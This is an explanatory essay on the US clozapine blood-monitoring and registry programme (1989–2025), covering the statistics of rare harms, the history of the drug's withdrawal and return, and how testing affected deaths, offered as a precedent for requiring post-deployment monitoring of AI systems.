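# Clozapine blood monitoring as a precedent for compulsory monitoring of deployed AI systems

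## Rare harms and why they are looked for after release

Clozapine is an antipsychotic drug for people with schizophrenia whose symptoms persist on other medicines. They make up roughly a fifth to a third of people with the illness, and clozapine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for them. In the trial behind that approval, 30% of the patients on clozapine had responded after six weeks, compared with 4% of those on an older antipsychotic, according to the FDA briefing document *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024).

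In a small share of patients, clozapine also severely depletes the neutrophils, the most common white blood cells and the body's main defence against bacteria. The blood test measures the absolute neutrophil count (ANC), the number of neutrophils in a microlitre of blood. A count below 500 is severe neutropenia, which older sources call agranulocytosis. It can kill because an infection that the body would normally contain can spread, sometimes into the bloodstream. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* (Mijovic and MacCabe, 2020) lists fever, mouth ulcers and a sore throat as the typical signs, though some patients have no symptoms even at very low counts. Doctors stop the drug at once and treat any infection with antibiotics. The condition lasts about 12 days on average, and around 3% of the patients who develop it die.

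FDA found that 0.4% of patients in the US veterans' health system developed severe neutropenia in their first year on clozapine. An earlier study found 0.8%, and the drug's 1989 label gave 1.3%. Even the lowest of these is 1 patient in 250, which is uncommon rather than rare. Deaths from it are much rarer. *Clozapine-associated adverse drug reactions in 38,349 psychiatric inpatients*, which covers 1993 to 2016, reports them in 0.005% of everyone treated (1 in 20,000) and cites a meta-analysis that found 0.013% (about 1 in 7,700). Most of those patients presumably had regular blood tests, so the death rate would be higher without testing.

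From 1989 until the FDA abolished the programme in June 2025, US rules made the supply of clozapine conditional on blood tests and a central patient registry. AI systems such as chatbots, driverless cars and general-purpose models (models that people can use for many purposes their developers did not choose) may work acceptably nearly all the time and fail badly in rare cases. Some laws and proposals would therefore require post-deployment monitoring, which means systematically tracking a system's behaviour and effects once it is in use. The clozapine programme is a precedent because a regulator required similar monitoring for 36 years, for a harm it could measure.

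### Why testing before release misses rare harms

Companies test a new drug on volunteers before they apply for approval, and the number of volunteers limits which harms they can find. For drugs meant for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening, the international standard is *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). *Population Exposure* anticipates about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 of them on the drug for six months and 100 for a year. It notes that testing on this scale is "not expected to characterise rare adverse events", such as those that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

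Real trial programmes have stayed near that size or shrunk. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary drugs and 333 for "orphan" drugs, which treat rare diseases. The median for vaccines was much higher, at 9,772. Across all drugs, the yearly median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years from 2017 on.

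A short calculation, the rule of three, gives the most that a trial with no cases can prove. Suppose a harm strikes each user independently with probability p. One user escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all n users in a trial escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a trial with no cases would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

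n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n users comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. This matches the only such figure in the guideline. ICH wrote that following 100 patients for a year without a serious event gives reasonable assurance that the true yearly rate is no higher than 3%.

The same formula, run backwards, gives the number of users it takes to find a harm of known frequency. For a harm that strikes 1 user in 10,000, roughly the range of clozapine deaths, n is 3 divided by 0.0001, or 30,000 people (29,956 without the approximation). With that many users there is a 95% chance of at least one case. It is tempting to think that 10,000 users should be enough to see a 1-in-10,000 event, but they leave a 37% chance of seeing nothing. Smaller trials do worse:

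| People tested | Highest rate still plausible if none is harmed | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 333 (median orphan drug) | 1 in 111 | 97% |
| 1,787 (median ordinary drug) | about 1 in 600 | 84% |
| 9,772 (median vaccine) | about 1 in 3,300 | 38% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

A single case provides little evidence. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a protocol for studying a drug already on the market, starts from a reaction rate of 0.079%. By the rule of three, about 3,800 participants would probably yield at least one reaction. The investigators plan to enrol 20,000 because they also want a usable estimate of the rate and some idea of who is at risk.

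A drug's harm also has to stand out from cases that would have happened anyway. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months (3,000 person-years) without a single liver failure. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1 per 1,000 person-years. But if liver failure normally occurs at 1 per 100,000 person-years, the drug could multiply the risk almost a hundredfold and still be consistent with these data. Clozapine was an easy case in this respect. Mijovic and MacCabe put drug-induced agranulocytosis in the general population at between 1.6 and 7 cases per million people, so a handful of cases among a few thousand clozapine patients was hard to attribute to chance. A suicide among a chatbot's users is much harder to interpret, because some people in any large group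 will die by suicide whether or not they use a chatbot.

Trials can also be too short. Mijovic and MacCabe cite a median of 56 days from the first dose of clozapine to severe neutropenia. The comparison that supported US approval ran for six weeks, or 42 days, so more than half of cases with that timing would have fallen after its end. (Doctors already knew of the danger by then, from deaths in Finland in the 1970s.)

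The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. Running 30,000 test conversations costs far less than enrolling 30,000 patients in a trial, but the rule only holds if the tests resemble real use, and a developer who changes the model has to start counting again. A rare harm can also affect more people, since a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users would affect 10,000 people in a system with 100 million users.

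### Four things that "monitoring" can mean

Monitoring a product in use can mean at least four different things, and the kind of monitoring a scheme does greatly affects what it can detect.

One way to look for a rare harm after release is to test each user for an early sign, a measurable change that comes before the harm and leaves time to act. For clozapine, the sign is a falling neutrophil count. Under the most recent US schedule, patients have a blood test weekly for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

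A gate is a rule that use may not start or continue until the user has passed a required check. For clozapine, the shorthand is "no blood, no drug". In the 2015 version of the US programme, a pharmacist needed a new authorisation for every prescription. The pharmacist could get one only if the prescriber was certified, the patient was on the central record, and the blood sample was no more than seven days old. The blood count also had to be acceptable, unless the prescriber had formally decided to continue treatment despite a low count. A gate like this makes testing much more likely, but it also means that a late form can stop a patient's treatment, just as a bad result can.

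A registry is a central record in which every user must enrol and have their results entered. Its main statistical use is to count the people exposed, because a count of harms gives no rate without that denominator. Clinics can also use it to share warnings. From 1989 the maker of clozapine kept a list of patients who had had severe neutropenia on the drug, and pharmacists had to check it before dispensing, so that a patient who changed doctors would not restart the drug by accident.

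Incident reporting collects reports of harm after it has happened. In the United States, patients and health workers can send such reports to an FDA programme called MedWatch. They do not have to prove that the drug was to blame, because the legal definition of an adverse drug experience covers events "whether or not considered drug related". This breadth means that reports can reveal a harm nobody had thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how often it occurs. Hammad and colleagues point out that many events go unreported and that analysts often have to estimate the number of users from sales or prescription data. News coverage or lawsuits can also increase the number of reports without any change in the harm itself.

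Under US law, most of these are separate tools. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* allows FDA to attach a safety programme, known as a REMS, to a drug whose risks call for more than a warning on the label. The permitted requirements include dispensing only on evidence such as laboratory results, monitoring each patient, and enrolling patients in a registry. FDA can impose any of these without the others, but its requirements must be proportionate to the specific risk and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug.

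FDA chose all three for clozapine. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024) lists them together, along with compulsory certification for prescribers and pharmacies. Leah Hart, who presented alongside Farchione, traced the same combination back to the manufacturer's 1989 system. Incident reporting applies to medicines generally, so US clozapine patients were subject to all four kinds of monitoring at once. When it ended the programme, FDA (2025) dropped the gate and the registry but still advised testing patients' blood on the same schedule and kept asking for reports of side effects.

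AI rules so far rely mostly on incident reporting. Reporting can help protect later users, but it does nothing for the first person harmed, and without a count of users it cannot show whether the harm is getting more or less common.

### Five questions for any monitoring scheme

Whether something like the clozapine system could work for another product depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Is there an early sign? Something has to change before the harm does, and it should change in most of the people who are heading for harm and in few of those who are not. Neutrophil counts do fairly well on the first point and less well on the second. Many people of African and some Middle Eastern descent have benign ethnic neutropenia, a naturally low but harmless count, and under a single cut-off for everyone some of them fail a test that is supposed to detect danger.

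2. Does it leave time to act? The gap between tests has to be shorter than the gap between the sign and the harm. Taylor, Vallianatou and colleagues (2022), in *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis*, studied nine life-threatening episodes at a London mental health service. The count took 8.4 days on average to fall from above 2,000 to below 500, with a range of 2 to 15 days. A weekly test has a reasonable chance of catching a fall like that early. A monthly test mostly does not. For a failure that unfolds within one conversation, or in the second before a crash, no schedule of periodic checks on the user would be fast enough.

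3. Can use be stopped, and does stopping help? A doctor can withdraw clozapine the same day, and the neutrophils usually come back. Both halves of the question can fail for other products. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it has no way to recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded. And stopping only helps if the damage is still reversible at that point.

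4. Are all users counted, and are their outcomes known? A registry with compulsory enrolment takes care of the counting. Outcomes are more difficult, because somebody has to find out what happened to the patient who stopped turning up for tests, and that patient may be the one who fell ill. Where there is no registry, a company may know how many accounts it has and still know nothing about what became of the people behind them.

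5. What benefit does the monitoring cost? Under a gate, a missed blood test can mean an interruption in treatment for a severe illness. The manufacturers estimated that full enforcement of the US rules could withhold or delay clozapine for more than 45,000 patients a year, FDA reported, in a country where just under 148,000 people received it from outpatient pharmacies in 2023. Between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans have the kind of schizophrenia it is meant for. Blood tests explain only part of that gap, since clozapine has other serious side effects and many patients struggle to see a psychiatrist at all.

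## Clozapine's withdrawal and its return under compulsory blood tests, 1975 to 2005

Clozapine reached patients in German-speaking countries in the early 1970s and in Scandinavia a little later. It worked against psychosis without the stiffness and tremor that other antipsychotics caused. In 1975, Finnish doctors reported that patients on the drug were losing their neutrophils and dying of infections. The Swiss manufacturer, Sandoz (later Novartis), withdrew it from most markets.

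### The Finnish deaths

Published accounts of the Finnish cluster give 16 to 18 cases and seven to nine deaths. Much of the confusion about cases comes from mixing mild and severe ones. Kane, Honigfeld and colleagues (1988), in *Clozapine for the Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenic*, count 16 patients with low neutrophils, of whom 13 had severe neutropenia and eight died. Taylor and colleagues trace the numbers through successive Finnish reports, from eight cases among about 2,000 patients in 1975 to 17 among about 3,000 in a fuller, later analysis. Only ten of the 17 were severe, and seven of those ten patients died. Both counts that separate out severe cases imply that 0.3% to 0.5% of patients developed severe neutropenia and more than half of them died.

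All 16 cases came from seven hospitals in the south-west, although hospitals across the country used the drug and the seven used no more of it on average than the others. Researchers traced the patients' ancestry back six generations and found no evidence of a genetic cause, but they could not rule one out.

The same researchers put the Finnish rate at 2.1 cases per 1,000 patient-months. If that figure covers all 16 cases, it implies about 7,600 patient-months of use, or less than three months per patient. Most of the exposure therefore probably fell in the early months of treatment, when most cases occur. This may partly explain why the harm appeared so suddenly in Finland, while an estimate at the time put the risk elsewhere at only 0.027%. Under-reporting in other countries probably explains more, since US trials with regular blood counts later found rates well above Finland's.

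In the United States, Sandoz stopped its trials, and only a few centres kept supplying the drug on compassionate grounds. Hippius (1999), in *A Historical Perspective of Clozapine*, recalls that some patients who had done well on clozapine relapsed when they lost access to it. German psychiatrists protested, and a few countries allowed the drug under strict controls. Sandoz proposed weekly white-cell counts for the first 18 weeks of treatment. According to de Leon, Baldessarini and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to the FDA Proposing Major Changes in the US Clozapine Package Insert*, 90% of the Finnish cases had occurred within the first 18 weeks.

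As many as half of patients died when doctors diagnosed severe neutropenia only after an infection had set in, but none died when a blood test revealed it first and the doctor promptly stopped clozapine. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) cites this contrast as the reason to build an early-warning system. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of testing somewhat, because blood tests also find people who would have recovered without ever getting an infection, but it is hard to attribute so large a difference to that alone.

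### The trial that brought clozapine back

Sandoz resumed US development of clozapine in 1982. According to Psychiatric News' *‘Godfather of Clozapine’ Calls for End to REMS* (2024), the FDA set three conditions for approval. Sandoz had to restrict its research to patients whom other drugs had failed, show that clozapine was better than established antipsychotics, and have a system that supplied the drug only to patients who had regular blood tests.

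Kane and colleagues ran the decisive trial at 16 centres. They admitted 319 inpatients who had gone through at least three courses of antipsychotics in the previous five years without relief. The typical patient was a 35-year-old man who had been in hospital for about two years. To confirm that the patients were resistant to treatment, the investigators first gave them up to six weeks of haloperidol, an older antipsychotic, at high doses. Only 5 of 305 responded, and they excluded those five.

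The researchers then randomly assigned 268 patients, who had already tried nearly every other treatment, to six weeks of clozapine (126 patients) or chlorpromazine (142), another older antipsychotic. Neither the patients nor the staff knew which drug each patient was getting. Everyone on chlorpromazine also took benztropine to reduce stiffness and tremor, side effects that might have revealed which drug they were on. Patients counted as responders if their symptom score fell by at least 20% and they ended the trial either mildly ill at most or with a low total score. On clozapine, 30% of patients responded, compared with 4% on chlorpromazine, a difference of about one extra responder for every four patients given clozapine instead of chlorpromazine.

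None of the 126 patients developed severe neutropenia, but the investigators had limited treatment to six weeks except for patients who had already benefited, because most known cases had begun between the sixth and eighteenth weeks. By the rule of three, the result is compatible with a true six-week rate of up to 2.4%.

### The evidence behind the 1989 label

FDA approved clozapine in 1989 with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The warning put the risk of severe neutropenia at 1.3% after one year, based on 15 cases among 1,743 US patients who had taken the drug before approval. That figure is higher than the 0.86% obtained by dividing 15 by 1,743.

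The difference arises because many patients did not take clozapine for a full year. Someone who stopped after a month had only a month in which to become a case, but simple division counts that person as if they had been at risk all year. The usual remedy is a life table. It splits the year into intervals and, in each one, divides the new cases (d) by the patients still taking the drug (n). The chance of getting through the year unharmed is the product of the chances of getting through each interval, so

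cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Suppose that 1,000 patients start and 8 become cases in the first three months. Another 492 stop for other reasons at the end of that period, and 2 of the remaining 500 become cases later in the year. Simple division gives 10 in 1,000, or 1.0%. The life table gives 1 − (0.992 × 0.996), or 1.2%. An earlier US analysis that Kane and colleagues cite shows a wider gap. Ten cases among 894 patients is 1.1% by division but 2% at 52 weeks by life table, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 4%. The width of that interval shows how uncertain the rate was when FDA was deciding on its rules.

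The warning also cited 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, of which 35%, or about 39, were fatal. Many of those patients had probably not had regular blood tests, and doctors may be more likely to report a case when the patient dies. By contrast, all ten patients in the earlier US analysis had recovered. The FDA acknowledged in the warning that nobody knew the death rate under strict weekly testing.

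### How the original system worked

Before a patient could start clozapine, a physician, a pharmacist and a third person responsible for quality assurance had to register together with the manufacturer's Clozaril National Registry (Clozaril is the brand name). They then registered the patient by initials, sex, date of birth and Social Security number. Registry staff checked these details against the records of everyone who had had a severe blood reaction to the drug. If the patient was not among them, the doctor took a first blood count.

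From then on the patient had a blood test every week for as long as treatment lasted, and for four weeks after it ended. The doctor wrote the result on a three-part form and sent it to the pharmacist, who could then hand over one week's supply. Without a current count the pharmacist could not dispense. The rules used the total white-cell count as well as the count of granulocytes, a group of white cells that consists mostly of neutrophils:

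| Result (cells per microlitre) | What the doctor had to do |
|---|---|
| White cells below 3,500 before treatment | Not start clozapine |
| White cells below 3,000, or granulocytes below 1,500 | Interrupt treatment and test twice a week until white cells rose above 3,500 |
| White cells below 2,000, or granulocytes below 1,000 | Stop clozapine for good |

The permanent ban therefore began well above the threshold for severe neutropenia, which is 500. The reason for the ban was that a second episode tends to come sooner and be more severe. Honigfeld and colleagues cite nine patients who took clozapine again after a blood reaction. Their counts took an average of 24.4 weeks to fall the first time and 14.6 weeks the second. Nine patients are weak evidence for a lifetime ban, especially one that also applied to patients who had never reached the severe range. Britain licensed clozapine again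 in 1989 with the same thresholds. *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* (Silva, Legge and colleagues, 2025) describes these thresholds as arbitrary but with a wide margin of safety.

Registry staff also checked the records afterwards for missing tests and for prescriptions that had continued despite low counts. They could retrain a clinic's staff or threaten to remove the clinic from the registry. Honigfeld and colleagues report that adherence to weekly testing reached 97% when supply depended on the test, compared with an estimated 30% to 45% in the 1970s.

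### The dispute over the price of testing

At first Sandoz sold the drug and the blood tests only as a package, for about $9,000 per patient per year. The price covered weekly visits by Caremark, a home-care company, to draw blood, and analysis by a laboratory Sandoz chose. The FDA required the tests but did not require patients to buy them from Sandoz. State governments, which paid for much of the care of people with severe schizophrenia, objected that their own hospitals and clinics could do the testing for less.

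More than 20 states sued Sandoz, arguing that it was breaking antitrust law through tying, or making customers buy one product to get another. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, made a similar complaint. Sandoz opened the testing to other providers in 1991 and later settled with the states and the commission. The commission's order barred Sandoz from making patients buy other services along with the drug. By the time Honigfeld and colleagues described the system, doctors could use any laboratory they liked, but the manufacturer still kept the registry.

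### What the registry found

*Clozapine-Induced Agranulocytosis: Incidence and Risk Factors in the United States* (Alvir, Lieberman and colleagues, 1993) was the first large analysis of the registry. It followed 11,555 patients who had taken clozapine between February 1990, when sales began, and April 1991. Of these patients, 73 developed severe neutropenia and 2 died. The life-table risk was 0.80% at one year (95% confidence interval 0.61% to 0.99%) and 0.91% at eighteen months. Of the 73 cases, 61 began within three months of starting treatment. The risk was higher in women and rose with age.

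The trials could not have produced several of these findings. Their 15 cases were enough to show that the risk was about 1%, but a registry of everyone on the drug could show when the risk was highest and which patients faced more of it.

Honigfeld and colleagues then reported on the registry's first five years, through 1994. Of 99,502 patients, 382 (0.38%) developed severe neutropenia and 12 died from it, about 1 death per 8,300 patients. The researchers estimated that without the registry there would have been 995 cases and up to 149 deaths. Novartis funded the work and employed most of the investigators, and Honigfeld had overseen clozapine's US development at Sandoz.

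Registry data also let researchers weigh the blood risk against clozapine's effect on overall mortality. Honigfeld and colleagues cite a study of 67,072 registered patients which found that people taking clozapine were less likely to die of any cause than people not taking it, mostly because far fewer died by suicide. The drug itself probably explains much of this difference. The weekly appointments for compulsory blood tests may also have helped, because staff saw each patient often enough to notice suicidal plans.

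### How many deaths did testing prevent?

The estimate of up to 149 expected deaths is a number of cases multiplied by a fatality rate, and both figures are less reliable than they appear.

Honigfeld and colleagues assumed that 1% of patients would have developed severe neutropenia without the registry, the low end of the 1% to 2% that earlier research had suggested, and compared this with the 0.38% they observed. But the 0.38% is the number of cases divided by the number of patients, while the earlier range describes cumulative risk, which allows for patients who stopped early. The improvement is smaller when both figures are cumulative. By life table, the one-year risk fell from 1.3% before approval to 0.80% in the registry's first fifteen months.

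Another problem with using the earlier US patients to estimate what would happen without testing is that they had blood tests too. Kane and colleagues describe "intensive precautionary monitoring" of patients who took clozapine after the Finnish deaths. The expected 995 cases therefore partly reflect what happens when doctors are already testing.

Researchers also dispute whether testing prevents severe neutropenia itself, as distinct from deaths from it. Honigfeld and colleagues argue that it does. About as many patients developed a low white-cell count under the registry as before it (2.95% and 2.8%), but fewer went on to severe neutropenia, as one would expect if stopping the drug early halted the decline. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a statement by European experts, cites a meta-analysis of 108 studies in which severe neutropenia was equally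 common before and after compulsory testing began in 1990. The meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either, because many patients in the older studies had regular tests, and more testing finds more cases that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The fatality rate is harder still to defend. Honigfeld and colleagues took it from mianserin, an antidepressant that can also cause severe neutropenia and kills about 20% of the patients in whom it does so. They acknowledge that those patients differ from people with schizophrenia. The arithmetic does not match, either: 20% of 995 is 199 deaths, whereas 149 is 15%. Other plausible fatality rates give very different answers:

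| Cases without the registry | Fatality rate and where it comes from | Expected deaths | Deaths averted (expected minus 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 995 | 35% (worldwide reports in the 1989 label) | 348 | 336 |
| 995 | 20% (mianserin) | 199 | 187 |
| 995 | 15% (implied by the published estimate) | 149 | 137 |
| 995 | 7% to 10% (all drug-induced cases) | 70 to 100 | 58 to 88 |
| 995 | 5% (recent drug-induced cases) | 50 | 38 |
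| 382 | 5%, if testing prevents no cases | 19 | 7 |

*Rethinking Clozapine*, a review of the drug, gives the 7% to 10% figure, and Silva and colleagues give the 5%. They attribute the recent decline in deaths to earlier recognition and to growth factors, which are drugs that stimulate the bone marrow to make neutrophils. If the fatality rate had dropped from 15% to 5% without compulsory testing, expected deaths would have dropped from 149 to 50. Better treatment could therefore account for 99 of the 137 avoided deaths that the published estimate implicitly credits to the registry.

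This probably overstates the role of treatment. The first growth factor for neutrophils reached the US market only in 1991, so the 5% is too low for much of the period. And weekly blood tests themselves provide "earlier recognition". At fatality rates of 7% to 20%, the registry averted 58 to 187 deaths if it prevented about 600 cases, and 15 to 64 if it prevented none. It very likely saved lives, probably tens over five years and possibly more than a hundred. The data do not allow a more exact estimate because every US patient was in the registry, leaving no comparison group.

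### How the data led to fewer tests

Novartis kept analysing the registry and sent FDA new results in 1994, 1995 and 1997. The last of these covered 96,821 patients, some of whom the company had followed for up to five and a half years. The risk was heavily concentrated at the start. It peaked between the second and third months, at 29.1 cases per 1,000 person-years, and had fallen by more than 90% after the first six months. The right-hand column below converts each rate into the number of weekly blood tests that patients would take for each case that occurred:

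| Time since starting clozapine | Cases per 1,000 person-years | Weekly tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 8.6 | about 6,000 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 0.7 | about 74,000 |
| 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 | about 130,000 |
| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 | about 260,000 |

The risk never fell to the level of the general population, which Novartis put at 3 to 7 cases per million person-years. Even the lowest rate in the table is about 30 to 70 times that, though the FDA described it as roughly 100 times. Still, weekly testing in the fifth year required more than 40 times as many tests per case as in the first six months.

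Everyone in the data was having weekly tests, and doctors had taken many of the patients with falling counts off the drug before they could become cases. The low rates later in treatment therefore do not prove that late testing is unnecessary. To address this, Novartis modelled what would happen if testing stopped. The model projected 3.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 person-years if patients had weekly tests for six months and none afterwards. The projection was 5.2 on the pessimistic assumption that every patient with a moderately or severely low count would have developed severe neutropenia.

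The company argued that FDA already accepted similar rates for other drugs without making blood tests compulsory. It cited 3 cases per 1,000 person-years for sulfasalazine, an anti-inflammatory drug, and at least 8 for ticlopidine, which prevents blood clots. This is a fair point about consistency, but it could equally have supported more blood testing of patients on ticlopidine.

FDA took the data to its advisory committee on psychiatric drugs in July 1997. The committee unanimously supported reducing the tests to one every two weeks after the first six months. It also recommended making them optional after the first year. FDA adopted only the first change. From 1998, patients could move to a test every two weeks after six months, but they had to continue the tests for as long as they took the drug.

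In 2003 the committee returned to the question and voted to allow less frequent tests for patients whose counts had stayed normal throughout their first year, but this time it recommended keeping the tests compulsory. It also supported measuring the neutrophil count as well as the total white-cell count. FDA made both changes in 2005, setting the interval after the first year at four weeks, which is longer than a dangerous fall in neutrophils usually takes. A patient who stayed on clozapine for five years with normal counts would have had about 260 blood tests under the 1989 rules, about 143 under the 1998 schedule and about 91 under the 2005 schedule.

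## What the blood count detects and what it misses

The neutrophil count measured by each test can collapse within days. Half of the neutrophils in the blood disappear within seven to nine hours, so the bone marrow must constantly replace them. If replacement stopped completely, a count of 2,000 would fall to 500 in less than a day. Real falls take longer, presumably because the marrow fails gradually or has cells in reserve, but they can still happen between two tests.

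### What a test can catch in time

The nine life-threatening London episodes that Taylor and colleagues studied all occurred in patients on weekly tests. In five, the count fell from above 2,000 to below 500 within seven days, so a patient could have a normal result one week and a severely low one the next. An earlier study of 38 patients, which Taylor and colleagues cite, also found that the fall took about a week on average. Honigfeld and colleagues describe a more gradual decline, often over several weeks, and call falls within a single week much less common.

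Part of this disagreement probably comes from which cases each group counted. Taylor and colleagues started with 23 episodes with a neutrophil count of 500 or lower. They kept only those in which the count stayed low and the patient had an infection or received treatment to prevent or shorten one. In four of the excluded episodes, the count was back to normal by the next day. Another difference is that Honigfeld and colleagues described total white cells rather than neutrophils alone.

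The nine episodes allow a rough estimate of how often a test would give a warning. Suppose the count falls in a straight line from 2,000 to 500 over D days. It then spends two-thirds of that time between 1,500, where British doctors have to stop the drug, and 500. If tests are T days apart and a fall can begin on any day between them, then

chance of a warning = (2D/3) ÷ T

up to a maximum of 100%. With a stopping threshold of 1,000, which the US adopted in 2015, the window shrinks to D/3. Averaging over the nine episodes gives these chances:

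| Stopping threshold | Weekly tests | Tests every two weeks | Tests every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 69% | 40% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 10% |

These figures probably overstate somewhat how often testing catches a fall. Taylor and colleagues measured D from the last test above 2,000 to the first below 500, and the fall itself happened somewhere within that span. However, British rules require extra tests after a borderline result, which makes a slow fall easier to catch.

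Even when a blood test gives no advance warning of severe neutropenia, it can still detect the condition before an infection sets in. After the London patients stopped clozapine, their counts took an average of 10.7 days to return above 1,500 in the seven episodes where doctors gave a growth factor, and 13 days in the other two. Honigfeld and colleagues give a typical recovery time of 14 to 24 days. Weekly testing will catch a low count that lasts ten days, but monthly testing can easily miss it.

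### FDA's review of 2,223 courses of treatment

To see what happens in ordinary care, FDA reviewers read patients' insurance records and blood results line by line. They followed 2,223 courses of clozapine that began between 2010 and 2020, each for up to six months. Blood results confirmed severe neutropenia in six courses, moderate neutropenia (500 to 999) in another six and mild neutropenia (1,000 to 1,499) in 32. Nine more patients had a diagnosis code for severe neutropenia but no blood result to support it.

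Only around half of the six severe cases had a blood test in the preceding 30 days, although weekly tests were required at that stage of treatment. Every patient with earlier tests showed a fall in blood count before the severe result, over a week or two in some and over several weeks or months in others.

Around half of six is about three people (FDA does not publish exact counts below five). If a share p of severe cases shows a fall beforehand, the probability that all three do is p³, which is 5% when p is 0.37. So the finding is compatible with a visible fall in as few as 37% of severe cases. It is also less informative than it sounds, because a normal count has to fall to reach 500. For safety, a test must show the fall early enough for the doctor to act, and three people are too few to establish whether it does.

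The sample was also unrepresentative. It included only 2,223 of the 164,971 courses in the database (1.3%). It excluded patients who had no billed blood tests or were missing a result for even one billed test. The patients were privately insured, and few of the results came from hospitals. About half of the severe cases had cancer or were having chemotherapy, which destroys neutrophils, so clozapine may not have been the cause.

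### Three alarms in four

A much larger body of data comes from Myles, Myles and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis examining the epidemiology of clozapine-associated neutropenia*, which pooled 108 studies. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* gives the number of users, 448,647, and some further results from the same analysis. Together they yield the following rates:

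| Outcome | Share of users | Per 1,000 new users |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 1,500 or lower | 3.8% (95% confidence interval 2.7% to 5.2%) | 38 |
| Count of 1,000 or lower | 1.3% | 13 |
| Count of 500 or lower (severe) | 0.9% (0.7% to 1.1%) | 9 |
| Death from neutropenia | 0.013% (0.01% to 0.017%) | 0.13 |

Severe neutropenia occurred in 0.9% of patients taking clozapine across all the studies, and in 0.7% in the better studies alone. About 2.1% of the patients with severe neutropenia died. The death rate among all patients taking clozapine was 0.013%, lower than the 0.019% obtained by multiplying 0.9% by 2.1%, presumably because different studies contributed to each figure. Severe neutropenia was most frequent about a month into treatment. Of these cases, 38% occurred in the first month, 56% within two months, 84% within 18 weeks and 89% within a year.

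The death rate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. *The prevalence of agranulocytosis and related death in clozapine-treated patients*, a meta-analysis of 36 studies with 260,948 patients, found a lower rate of severe cases (0.4%) but a death rate about four times as high (0.05%, or 1 in 2,000).

Of every 1,000 people who start clozapine, about 38 will at some point have a count of 1,500 or lower, and about 9 of those will go on to the severe range. The other 29, roughly three in four, are false alarms, because these people never develop severe neutropenia. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 leaves 13 alarms, of which 4 are false, but by the earlier estimate it also cuts the chance that a weekly test gives warning from 69% to 40%. When the FDA lowered the US threshold in 2015, it argued that doctors had become much better at treating severe neutropenia, which makes a late warning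 less dangerous than it was in 1989.

Some of the 29 may not be false alarms, because doctors usually stopped clozapine when the count fell. A patient who recovered after stopping might have recovered anyway, or might have become a severe case on the drug. Iceland offers a better test because its looser rules let doctors continue treatment. *Neutropenia and agranulocytosis during treatment of schizophrenia with clozapine versus other antipsychotics* (Ingimarsson, MacCabe and colleagues, 2016) followed 28 patients who stayed on clozapine for at least a year after a mild or moderate fall. None developed severe neutropenia, which is encouraging, but by the rule of three the true risk could still be as high as 11%. Taylor and colleagues also note that only some of the Icelandic patients had counts low enough that other countries would have required them to stop.

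Many mild falls in neutrophil count probably have nothing to do with clozapine. Taylor and colleagues cite a survey of the general US population in which 4.5% of black participants and 0.78% of white participants had neutropenia. Frequent testing makes doctors more likely to notice such a fall. A British patient has about 35 tests in the first year. If each test had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmless low result, 3.4% of patients would have at least one, which is close to the 3.8% that Myles and colleagues found. *Risk factors associated with blood dyscrasia during clozapine treatment* (Casetta, Loane and colleagues, 2026) also describes a study that compared the same patients on and off clozapine and found no significant difference in how often they had neutropenia.

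FDA pooled the randomised trials that compared clozapine with other antipsychotics. Neutrophil counts below 1,500 were 1.27 times as frequent on clozapine, and counts below 500, which indicate severe neutropenia, were 6.18 times as frequent. Both intervals include no difference (0.74 to 51 for the severe cases), but this is the pattern one would expect if clozapine causes sudden collapses and mild falls are mostly coincidence.

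Clinics could avoid many false alarms if they knew in advance who was at risk. Casetta and colleagues looked for predictors in 44 studies and found no strong ones among age, sex, dose and the other factors they examined. Genetic tests are not good enough either. According to Taylor and colleagues, the best one identifies 54% of cases.

### Why a steady number of cases does not mean that testing failed

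A blood test can save a patient without changing the number of severe neutropenia cases. If it shows a count of 300 before any infection, the patient is still recorded as a severe case, but the doctor can stop the drug and prevent a death. Myles and colleagues found that severe neutropenia was equally common before and after 1990. Critics of the tests sometimes take this as evidence that testing does nothing, but equal numbers of cases don't rule out that testing prevented deaths.

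Deaths per case are therefore a better measure. They fell from 35% in the 1989 warning to about 3% under weekly testing in the US by August 1997 (19 of 585 cases, according to the FDA).

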